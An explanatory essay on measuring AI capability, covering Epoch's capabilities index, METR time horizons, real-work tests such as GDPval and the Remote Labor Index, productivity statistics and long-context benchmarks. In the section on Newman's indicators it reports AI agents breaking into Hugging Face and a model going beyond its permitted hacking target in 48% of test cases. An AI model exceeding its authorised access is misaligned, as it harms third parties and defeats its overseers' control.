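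Overlapping results can extend the scale to models that never took the same test. Suppose the stronger model also takes a harder benchmark, again with a slope of 1, and scores 27%. The harder benchmark must be one unit above that model and three units above the first benchmark. A third model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so it is level with that benchmark, one unit above the stronger model and four above the weaker one. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the first benchmark, which it never took.

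Real scores never fit this neatly, and the slopes are also unknown, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models near its difficulty level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, the first of the ARC puzzle tests. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale.

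| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see more than twice as much progress as someone who followed only WeirdML.

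The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The formula would fit equally well if Epoch added 100 to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores therefore have meaning only in comparison with other models' scores, and GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

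Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do, and that they assume one for simplicity. To check how well the assumption holds, they compared the scores their formula predicts with the real ones. R², the share of the variation in the real scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. This is a lenient test, because the formula was fitted to the same scores. The errors also differed by developer. Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

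### The index in late 2026

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was about six points ahead of the trend.

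Epoch now also calculates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These figures account for gaps and noise in the data, but not for possible flaws in the formula or the choice of benchmarks.

The choice matters a good deal. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indexes for the two subjects. At that time Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, and its 170 in mathematics was a record. In software engineering it trailed by 164 to 167. A programmer who picked Astra because of the 99% would have picked the weaker model for the job. (Astra's overall score later rose to 169. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, so the score of an old model can change.)

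### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, is another way of pooling tasks. METR has skilled people do a range of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people needed for a task and h is the model's horizon. This is the same formula as Epoch's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, but METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch infers it from how well models do.

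Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, but that does not mean it can do any job that takes a person 12 hours. METR has warned repeatedly that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that success on them does not translate directly to other fields. The horizon also depends on who is timed. On some tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people who provided the standard times. The estimates are also very uncertain for the best models, because they succeed at most of METR's tasks.

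Ho and colleagues used time horizons to check their index. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. GPQA scores alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but only about ten models had scores on it.

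This is convergent evidence of the kind that Campbell and Fiske asked for, since the two measures assess difficulty by different methods. But it is weaker than 0.85 suggests. Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two measures of AI will agree about models from different years. Agreement about models of the same age would be stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb from the index's launch that five points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. The rule roughly holds for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which score 150 and 155 and have time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes, a difference of 1.3 doublings.

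### A benchmark and then the real thing

Mathematics is the defenders' best example. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reports that by September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of problems whose makers know all the answers. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

In the same season, models began to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. OpenAI broke a 48-year-old barrier in sphere packing, which asks how densely equal balls can fill a space, as Murtagh describes in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math*. One of its models also presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow (Bischoff considers what might follow in *Which million-dollar math problem could AI solve next?*). On 6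 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singles out a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can achieve even a slightly better approximation than the standard method.

Open problems are a good check on benchmark scores because nobody can leak their answers. If models had reached 94% on FrontierMath mainly through contamination or familiarity with the style of the questions, they should have failed at research. But they proved major results, so most of the rise in their scores probably reflected better mathematics.

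The case is much weaker evidence of what the score itself means. Nobody had worked out in advance at what score, whether 60% or 94%, open problems would be solved, so nobody could have used the benchmark to predict when the proofs would come. The systems may also not have been comparable, because a company seeking a famous proof can use far more computing power on it than anyone uses on a test question.

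Mathematicians also do more than find proofs. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and its citations often irrelevant. FrontierMath does not grade exposition. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved research problems. It removes the gap between the test and research, at least for solving problems.

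One success also has to be weighed against chess, where superhuman play led to nothing more general. The difference may be that FrontierMath requires the same skills as research, while chess programs could rely on search, but this explanation comes after the fact. To test the defenders' claim fairly, researchers would list benchmarks and predict, before the scores rise, which real achievement each one should precede.

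### The y-axis objection

People who look at a chart of the index usually want to know how fast the line is rising and whether it is bending upwards. Epoch encourages this to some extent by calling the scale linear in its *FAQ*, where it explains that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things we care about need not rise in step with the index.

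Critics reply that the spacing on the vertical axis comes from the curve that Epoch assumed. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each step from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% counts as one unit on the logistic curve. But other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark results about as well, and they space the models differently.

If three models score 27%, 50% and 88%, the logistic curve makes the gap in estimated ability between the second and third twice the gap between the first and second. The ratio is 1.4 with the curve 1 − exp(−e^x), which climbs slowly at first and quickly near the top, and 2.7 with its mirror image, exp(−e^(−x)). The models' order is the same on all three curves.

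The time horizon shows the same thing on a larger scale. Plotted against time, the index rises in a fairly straight line while the horizon curves sharply upward, although their results for the models are mostly consistent. The index roughly follows the logarithm of the horizon, so the same progress appears as linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon.

A second part of the objection is that the benchmarks change along with the models, because designers aim for tests that separate the current models and the next few. The slopes in Epoch's formula are meant to correct for newer benchmarks that separate models more sharply, but the correction is reliable only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which nobody has reason to expect.

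Whether AI progress sped up in 2024 is disputed. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the top score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. It links both changes to reasoning models and to more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

But many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in the same period, and their slopes are on average about one and a half times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. METR's collection has a similar change, from very short software tasks to longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. Both measures could therefore show an acceleration because testers had started to give reasoning tests to reasoning models. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows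 no acceleration. This is consistent with that explanation, but one benchmark is not enough to confirm it.

Ho and colleagues also ran their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data in which progress was steady. On average, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time. In the real data, they found that growth had become 1.95 times as fast, slightly under their threshold of two. Progress may well have sped up in 2024, since reasoning models were a real technical change, but the index and the time horizon should count as less than two independent pieces of evidence that it did.

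### Does the order survive?

Defenders can give up the claim that distances between scores are meaningful and still defend the order. Some gaps between models can be measured without relying on those distances. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. Stretching the scale would change the gap in points but not the lag in months, which depends only on when closed models first reached the same score.

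There is good evidence from image recognition that model rankings carry over to other datasets better than scores do. Moritz Hardt summarizes it in "The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks", an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that shares its title with his 2025 book. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better elsewhere, even though researchers had put test data online and competed on it for years. According to statistical theory, test data should be kept locked away, and this practice should have made the results worthless. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material meant to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

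Hardt only partly agrees with the defenders, however. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says he considers them fundamentally broken but repairable. He thinks the old stability does not extend to today's language model benchmarks, for two reasons.

Developers now choose their own training data, so a worse model may have had more training for the test. In the earlier equation P = C + b + E, this means the inflation b differs from model to model. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice material just before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

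The other reason is that pooling results from many tasks into one ranking resembles an election, and every counting method can produce odd results. Suppose models A and B are ranked on three tasks, and the model with the lowest total rank wins. A beats B on two tasks, so A gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, B gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and A wins. Now two weak models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but happen to beat A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

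Hardt notes that the more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes. This is a problem for the defenders, who want diverse tests so that the tests' peculiarities cancel out. Epoch's index avoids this particular problem because it combines scores instead of ranks, but the *FAQ* warns that a model's value may shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models.

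The ranking is therefore more reliable when the models' scores are further apart. Fable 5.2 is 48 points above the first GPT-4, and no reasonable choice of curve or benchmarks would reverse their order. Astra and Fable 5.1 were two points apart when Lee compared them, and which one ranked higher depended on the subject.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* suggests that defenders and critics of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. Defenders think of a benchmark as a compass, used to judge whether one model is better than another, while critics think of it as a certificate that a model has reached a certain level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an employee, so even the two models at the top of the index did not earn a certificate.

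## The case for real-world measures instead of tests

In Epoch AI's trial, even the leading models fell short of an employee's standard. Some observers conclude that people should focus less on tests and more on the work itself. They would count the jobs that clients accept, the tasks that users pay for and changes in how much people produce. A client who orders a marketing campaign expects whoever does it to find the brand guidelines and the results of past campaigns in the company's files, and will complain if the details are wrong. A model that lacks the relevant ability will find it harder to satisfy such a client than to match an answer key. Training models to do well on these measures also does less harm, because work that clients accept is close to the real goal.

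### Newman's watch-list

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Steve Newman, January 2025) lists signs of fast AI progress that the public could observe. It also describes the slowest and fastest plausible routes to artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow route, AI is at least as much a part of everyday life by 2035 as smartphones are, but has not drastically changed the world. On the fast route, general intelligence could arrive around the end of 2028.

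Newman looked for signs that would differ between the two routes. Suppose someone considers both routes equally likely, then sees a sign that had a 90% chance of appearing on the fast route and an 80% chance on the slow one. The probability of the fast route rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If the sign had only a 20% chance of appearing on the slow route, it would rise to 82%. Newman expected scores on tidy mathematics and programming tasks to keep improving on both routes, so better scores alone would be weak evidence of which route we are on.

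One of the main signs of broader ability is whether reasoning models improve at tasks without clear right and wrong answers, because developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers. By late 2026 the models had clearly made the expected progress in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and models have proved major conjectures. Their progress at less clear-cut work is harder to judge, and the best evidence comes from tests in which professionals assess the results.

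Newman also looks for agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps) that work for hours on the open internet or a company network. Such agents would have to find information, revise their plans and resist scams, none of which is needed to answer a question in a chat window. The evidence on such agents is mixed. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which showed considerable skill in an open environment but also gave users a reason not to trust agents with more work. OpenAI then designed a test that gave its models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted target in 48% of cases, and its successor Astra in none.

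If users give AI longer and longer tasks and find the results worth the wait and the cost, that is evidence of useful ability, because they judge the results by their own needs. METR's time horizon measures what models can do in a test rather than what people delegate to them. Outsiders can't easily track this delegation because AI companies hold most of the usage records.

Adoption beyond enthusiasts would suggest that AI can adapt to a job as a new employee does, without users reorganising their work around it. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance platforms, reports that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr use AI tools. It also reports that Upwork, one of the largest platforms, told investors that AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. Many ordinary customers apparently now use AI for small jobs they used to pay for. But they still have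 to explain the job and check the result, and Epoch's trial suggests that models can't yet take on a job as a new employee would.

If the world was on the fast route, Newman expected major progress on many signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The mathematics sign has clearly appeared, and adoption has spread widely, but the new-employee standard remains unmet. Newman set few numerical thresholds, so people who disagreed about the pace of AI in January 2025 can still disagree about it after seeing these results.

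### Productivity inside AI companies

Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see the answer. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who came third among forecasters predicting AI progress in 2025, wants AI companies to make it visible. In an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, she calls observed productivity the ultimate real-world measure, especially productivity inside the leading AI companies.

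Cotra worries about a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Public benchmark scores might not show the start of such a loop, because companies usually publish them only when they release a model. A company could keep its best model for internal use and sell models only slightly better than its competitors'. Cotra therefore suggests companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

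AI companies are also a good place to look for gains from AI because they face few of the usual obstacles to adoption. Their employees know the tools well and can often use them before anyone else. If a bank gains little from AI, its staff may not be using it much, but that explanation is less plausible for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Company leaders often announce how much of their code AI writes, but Cotra would rather know what fraction of code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. If people must read every change, their reading speed limits the pace of the work however fast AI writes. Cotra also asks how much authority companies give AI over larger decisions, and wants more randomised trials. Trials with software developers have so far had mixed results.

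Delegation is still an imperfect measure of ability. A manager with a deadline may let AI review code because nobody else has time, and the fraction Cotra wants to know would rise even if the reviews were poor. Outsiders could detect this only if the company also published how many faults got through. Results from AI companies also may not carry over to other workplaces, since much of the work at AI companies is programming, where testing can catch many mistakes quickly.

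The companies might not publish such figures. They could instead send them to an organisation that releases only an industry average, but Cotra thinks people could guess which company caused a change because there are so few companies. They could also report confidentially to a government agency. Cotra doubts that a small agency could interpret the data quickly or raise an alarm that people would believe, and therefore favours public disclosure.

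### Tests built from paid work

Some researchers have tried to test models on realistic paid work while keeping the results comparable, as in a benchmark. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within them the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A task might be to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and a typical one takes a person about seven hours.

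To score a model on a subset of 220 tasks, professionals compare its work with that of a human expert in their occupation, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that later model.

A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing work is. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they most often found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and 23% favoured GPT-5. Such disagreement is normal, since two experts agree on only 71% of comparisons.

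The prompts also include details that employees often have to work out for themselves, such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out such details, shortening the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5's results got worse. A score of 85% therefore does not mean that a model could do 85% of the work in these occupations.

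*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its tasks directly from the freelance market. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI paid freelancers for work they had already done, and built a test of 240 projects. Each project includes a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished product. The projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours, though half took less than 12. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The best system in the first round succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Common faults included missing parts, corrupted files and videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

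Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, so Mazeika and colleagues consider the scoring highly reliable. But almost all the work failed, and two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The agreement rate will be more informative when models succeed more often.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first systems tested had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised drafts, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% probably came from the setup.

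| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them from their own work | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Most common work | Research and writing | Video, design, 3D models and other multimedia |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Best score in the original study | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Both tests compare AI with a paid professional, yet GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one and 6% on the other. The length of the projects is probably not the main reason, because success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as human working time rises. The kind of work seems to matter more. Mazeika and colleagues limited the index to work whose results evaluators can see or hear, and they left out many kinds of job, including back-end programming and anything that required contact with a client. Estimates of how much paid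 work AI can do depend on which work the testers sampled.

Realistic tasks don't rule out superficial solutions either. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and deliver realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover this. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI judge instead of people, GPT-5.5's success rate was 17.9%, almost three times the rate found by human evaluators. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did.

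Newer models do not always do better on such tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's own version of GDPval, which uses the Elo rating system from chess. With that gap, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took only 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45, so its lower score may reflect less work on each task rather than less ability. On a test of business workflows, Astra beat Sol by 69% to 60%.

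Brand and Burnham expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index improve. But both tests provide nearly everything a worker needs and don't allow the worker to ask the client questions. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that AI could take over whole jobs, though it would suggest that people could delegate many tasks and spend more time planning and checking.

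### Flukes and disappearing tasks

A program can reach some real-world milestones by a fluke, as happened with Racter's book. One milestone Newman has considered is an AI making an unsupervised contribution to public software, which a program could do by correcting a spelling mistake.

Milestones that need only one success are especially weak. A system that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, and people will hear about the success more often than the failures. Newman's better version takes a random sample of open requests from public software projects and counts how many of the AI's solutions the maintainers accept. For scientific discoveries, Newman excludes results that people would publish only because an AI produced them, and gives more weight to successes across several fields.

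Newman also points out a different problem with a random sample of current work. Once AI can do a kind of task, people stop offering that work to others. Imagine a freelance site with 100 open jobs, of which AI can do 40. Clients then use AI themselves for 30 of those 40. AI can do 10 of the remaining 70 jobs, so its success rate falls from 40% to 14% although its ability has not changed.

Something similar may be happening on Upwork, where Huxiu reports that the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026 while the whole market shrank by 19.1%. The Straits Times' *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (2026) calls the year a reckoning for platforms that sell well-defined projects such as copywriting. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study carried out with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, which also suggests a shift away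 from small jobs. Weak demand alone would not explain why entry-level projects fell faster than the market, though it could explain part of the overall decline.

Testers can avoid the shrinking pool by keeping a fixed set of old tasks, as the Remote Labor Index does. But that brings back the risk of contamination, and the set gradually stops resembling the work people currently pay for. Newman adds that testers can't keep the original software maintainers available to judge new solutions years later.

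### Why has productivity not surged?

If AI's abilities are growing as fast as test scores suggest, we might expect to see the effects across the economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) follows 12 indicators of economic transformation, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May.

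Sceptics can take this as confirmation that test scores overstate what models can do. If models do well mainly on well-defined tasks with all the information supplied, large gains in scores should produce only small gains at work. The low success rates on the Remote Labor Index support this view.

Others can reply that the ability exists but businesses have not yet used it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds that people may keep a job that AI could largely do because customers want human contact or an institution needs someone to be accountable. Newman agrees that regulation and entrenched interests can hold back adoption without slowing AI itself. But Newman argues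 that if inertia is the main obstacle, AI may still be inflexible, since a really adaptable system would be easy to adopt.

Even where people use AI, much of the gain can disappear in checking. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a GDPval task takes an expert 404 minutes and that GPT-5 produces an answer in about one-ninetieth of the time, or 4.5 minutes. The expert then needs 109 minutes to review the answer. If 39% of the answers are good enough and the expert does the other tasks from scratch, the average time is

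4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The saving is only 11%, but it would be 57% if 85% of the answers were good enough. Better models can therefore save much more time, though a 109-minute review would limit the saving to 72% even if every answer were good enough.

The effect on the economy also depends on how many hours AI affects. If AI helps with a share u of all working hours and saves a share s of the time spent on them, and people use the freed time for the same mix of work, then

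new output per hour = old output per hour / (1 − us)

Suppose u is 5%. A saving of 11% would raise output per hour by about 0.6%, and a saving of 57% would raise it by 2.9%. If these total gains arrived over several years, ordinary changes in productivity could easily hide them. If u then doubled to 10% while the saving stayed at 57%, the total gain would rise to about 6%, even though AI had not improved.

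The 2.1% figure is compatible with all these explanations. It is evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed most work, but only weak evidence about what the best models can do. Nobody can observe the same economy without AI, so it isn't clear whether AI contributed nothing or offset a slowdown. Comparing similar firms that use AI to different degrees would be more informative, especially if some received access by lottery.

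Output per hour and the number of jobs that clients hand over to AI are proxies for AI ability, because both also depend on prices, rules and habits. Anyone using such a figure to track ability needs to check that it rises when a better model arrives, and that it doesn't rise just as much when the old model becomes cheaper.

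## Long-context tests: does a score measure what its name says?

Long context is a good test of these three views because testers have built many different measures of what sounds like a single ability. A language model's context window is the most text it can handle at once, including the user's request, any attached documents and its own answer. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. That much input is roughly 700,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

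Context window size is a popular indicator, but it measures only how much text a model accepts. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models that had million-token windows in March 2026. On the same test, at or near that length, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%.

### Four abilities under one name

People who hear that a model can handle a million tokens tend to infer that it has several abilities. One is finding a fact, such as the notice period in a contract. Another is linking scattered facts, such as a promise on page 12 and a clause on page 300 that cancels it. A third is totaling something over a whole text, such as how many of 2,000 customer messages complain about late delivery. A fourth is keeping track of earlier steps in a long task, such as which repairs an agent has already tried during hours of fixing software.

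*Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that requires several steps. A model receives a pile of web pages and must work out the combined population of Germany's three most populous neighbours that were not founding members of the EU. It has to find the neighbours and their populations, use other information to rule out the founding members, and add up the three largest remaining figures. A wrong total doesn't show which step failed. Long-context tests differ mainly in which of these steps they include.

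### The needle test

Greg Kamradt, now at the ARC Prize Foundation, published the original needle test in 2023. He took essays by the investor Paul Graham and inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked a model what the best thing to do in San Francisco was.

The tester repeats this with different amounts of text and with the sentence at different depths in the text. Ten lengths and ten depths give a grid of 100 cells, each coloured by how well the model did. If the model finds the sentence near the beginning or end but misses it in the middle, the grid will show a band of failures across the middle rows. The test is cheap to run, a program can mark it, and the tester knows exactly where the answer is.

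The test is also easy to pass without understanding much. The question repeats most of the words in the hidden sentence, so an ordinary text search for "San Francisco" would find it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the sentence stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it, and that a single sentence can contain only a little evidence.

Leading models soon stopped failing the needle test. In 2024 both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone could download, found the needle every time in 128,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues call the plain version of the test largely saturated. Some developers still report it, though not always as proof that the whole context window works. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) includes a section on the needle test and also lists degradation near the end of the window among the model's limitations.

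### Taking away the shortcuts

RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, makes the needle harder to find by surrounding it with similar ones. The text may contain dozens of sentences that each assign a number to a different keyword, and the model must give the number for one keyword. Other tasks require more than finding a sentence. In one, the lines X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are far apart, and the model must name every variable equal to 12345. In another, it must identify the most common words in a long list of random nouns.

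The harder needles separated 2024's models much better. On a set of mostly RULER recall tasks at 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 99.9%, Llama-3.1-8B 95.2%, Qwen2.5-72B 38.4% and Mistral-Nemo 14.6%. But the best score was almost perfect, and a model could still look for the keyword from the question.

NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes that keyword. Ali Modarressi and colleagues published it in 2025. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives a sample item in which the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two share no useful word, so the model must know that the opera house is in Dresden and recognise the sentence as relevant.

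A model that lacked this knowledge would fail even on a short text, so NoLiMa scores need a short-text baseline. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) provides one for two small models. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering task, the same models fell from 86.4% to 77.0% and from 85.2% to 75.4%. The low starting scores on NoLiMa show that many of the errors had little to do with length. But the added length still reduced both models' NoLiMa scores by more than half, compared with about a tenth on the other task.

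Scores depend on what the filler contains as well as how long it is. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that passages related to the question lower NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, and that the gap widens as more passages are added. A result "at 128K" can therefore mean quite different things on two tests. A lawyer's files are full of passages that resemble the relevant one, so tests with random filler are probably too easy to show how well a model would handle legal work.

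### Order, links and totals

Multi-round retrieval tests, known as MRCR, give the model a long invented conversation in which a user keeps making similar requests, for example for poems about the same animal. The model then has to reproduce a specific one, such as the second poem. The target no longer stands out, because it comes from the same source as the text around it. Google introduced the test, and OpenAI extended it to versions with two, four and eight near-identical requests.

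An MRCR chart can miss a decline that occurs beyond the lengths it covers. GPT-5.2 scored 98.2% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and seemed nearly perfect, but its curve stopped at 256,000 tokens, the limit of its context window. The steep decline at greater lengths became visible only with GPT-5.4, which had a larger window.

OpenAI's GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links in a long list of connections between labelled points. The model might have to name every point exactly two steps from a given start. If the list contains A→B, A→C and B→D, the answer for A is D. The connections may be hundreds of pages apart. On texts under 128,000 tokens, AI Stats lists scores from 77.3% for o3 to 94% for GPT-5.2. On longer texts, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5.

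Following links in a list is rather different from answering questions about documents. Xu and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on about 14,000 long-text exercises in finding facts, combining them and solving mathematical problems. The models improved by 10.5, 5.8 and 7.3 points on AA-LCR, a test with questions about sets of real documents. On GraphWalks, which tests following links in a list, their scores changed by +1.1, −1.3 and +1.8. If both tests measured one long-context ability, the training should have raised both scores. The exercises may have included nothing like a graph search, but that would also mean that the two tests depend partly on separate skills.

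Totalling is harder still to infer from a needle score. Suppose a model handles each relevant item correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that it handles 100 items without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a model that almost never misses a single needle could still get most exact counts wrong.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, built a test of this ability, OOLONG. Half of it consists of long lists of short texts, such as messages that are either spam or not, each with a date and a user number. The model may have to say how many messages are spam, or whether spam became more common after a certain date. Nearly every line counts towards the answer. A near miss earns partial credit according to

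score = 0.75^|error|

so a count that is off by one scores 0.75 and a count that is off by five scores 0.24.

Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. To find out why, Bertsch and colleagues added the correct label to every message, so the models only had to select the right messages and count them. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models therefore judged individual messages quite well, and their main difficulty was selecting and counting them.

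The other half of OOLONG uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays the game Dungeons & Dragons for hours at a time. Fans had already counted the dice rolls and spells by hand. One question is how many cantrips (minor spells) the characters cast. On single episodes of about 55,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored about 59% and Claude Sonnet 4 about 51%. GPT-5's score fell by 16 points when it had to use a search tool instead of reading the whole transcript, so answering the questions takes more than a good keyword search.

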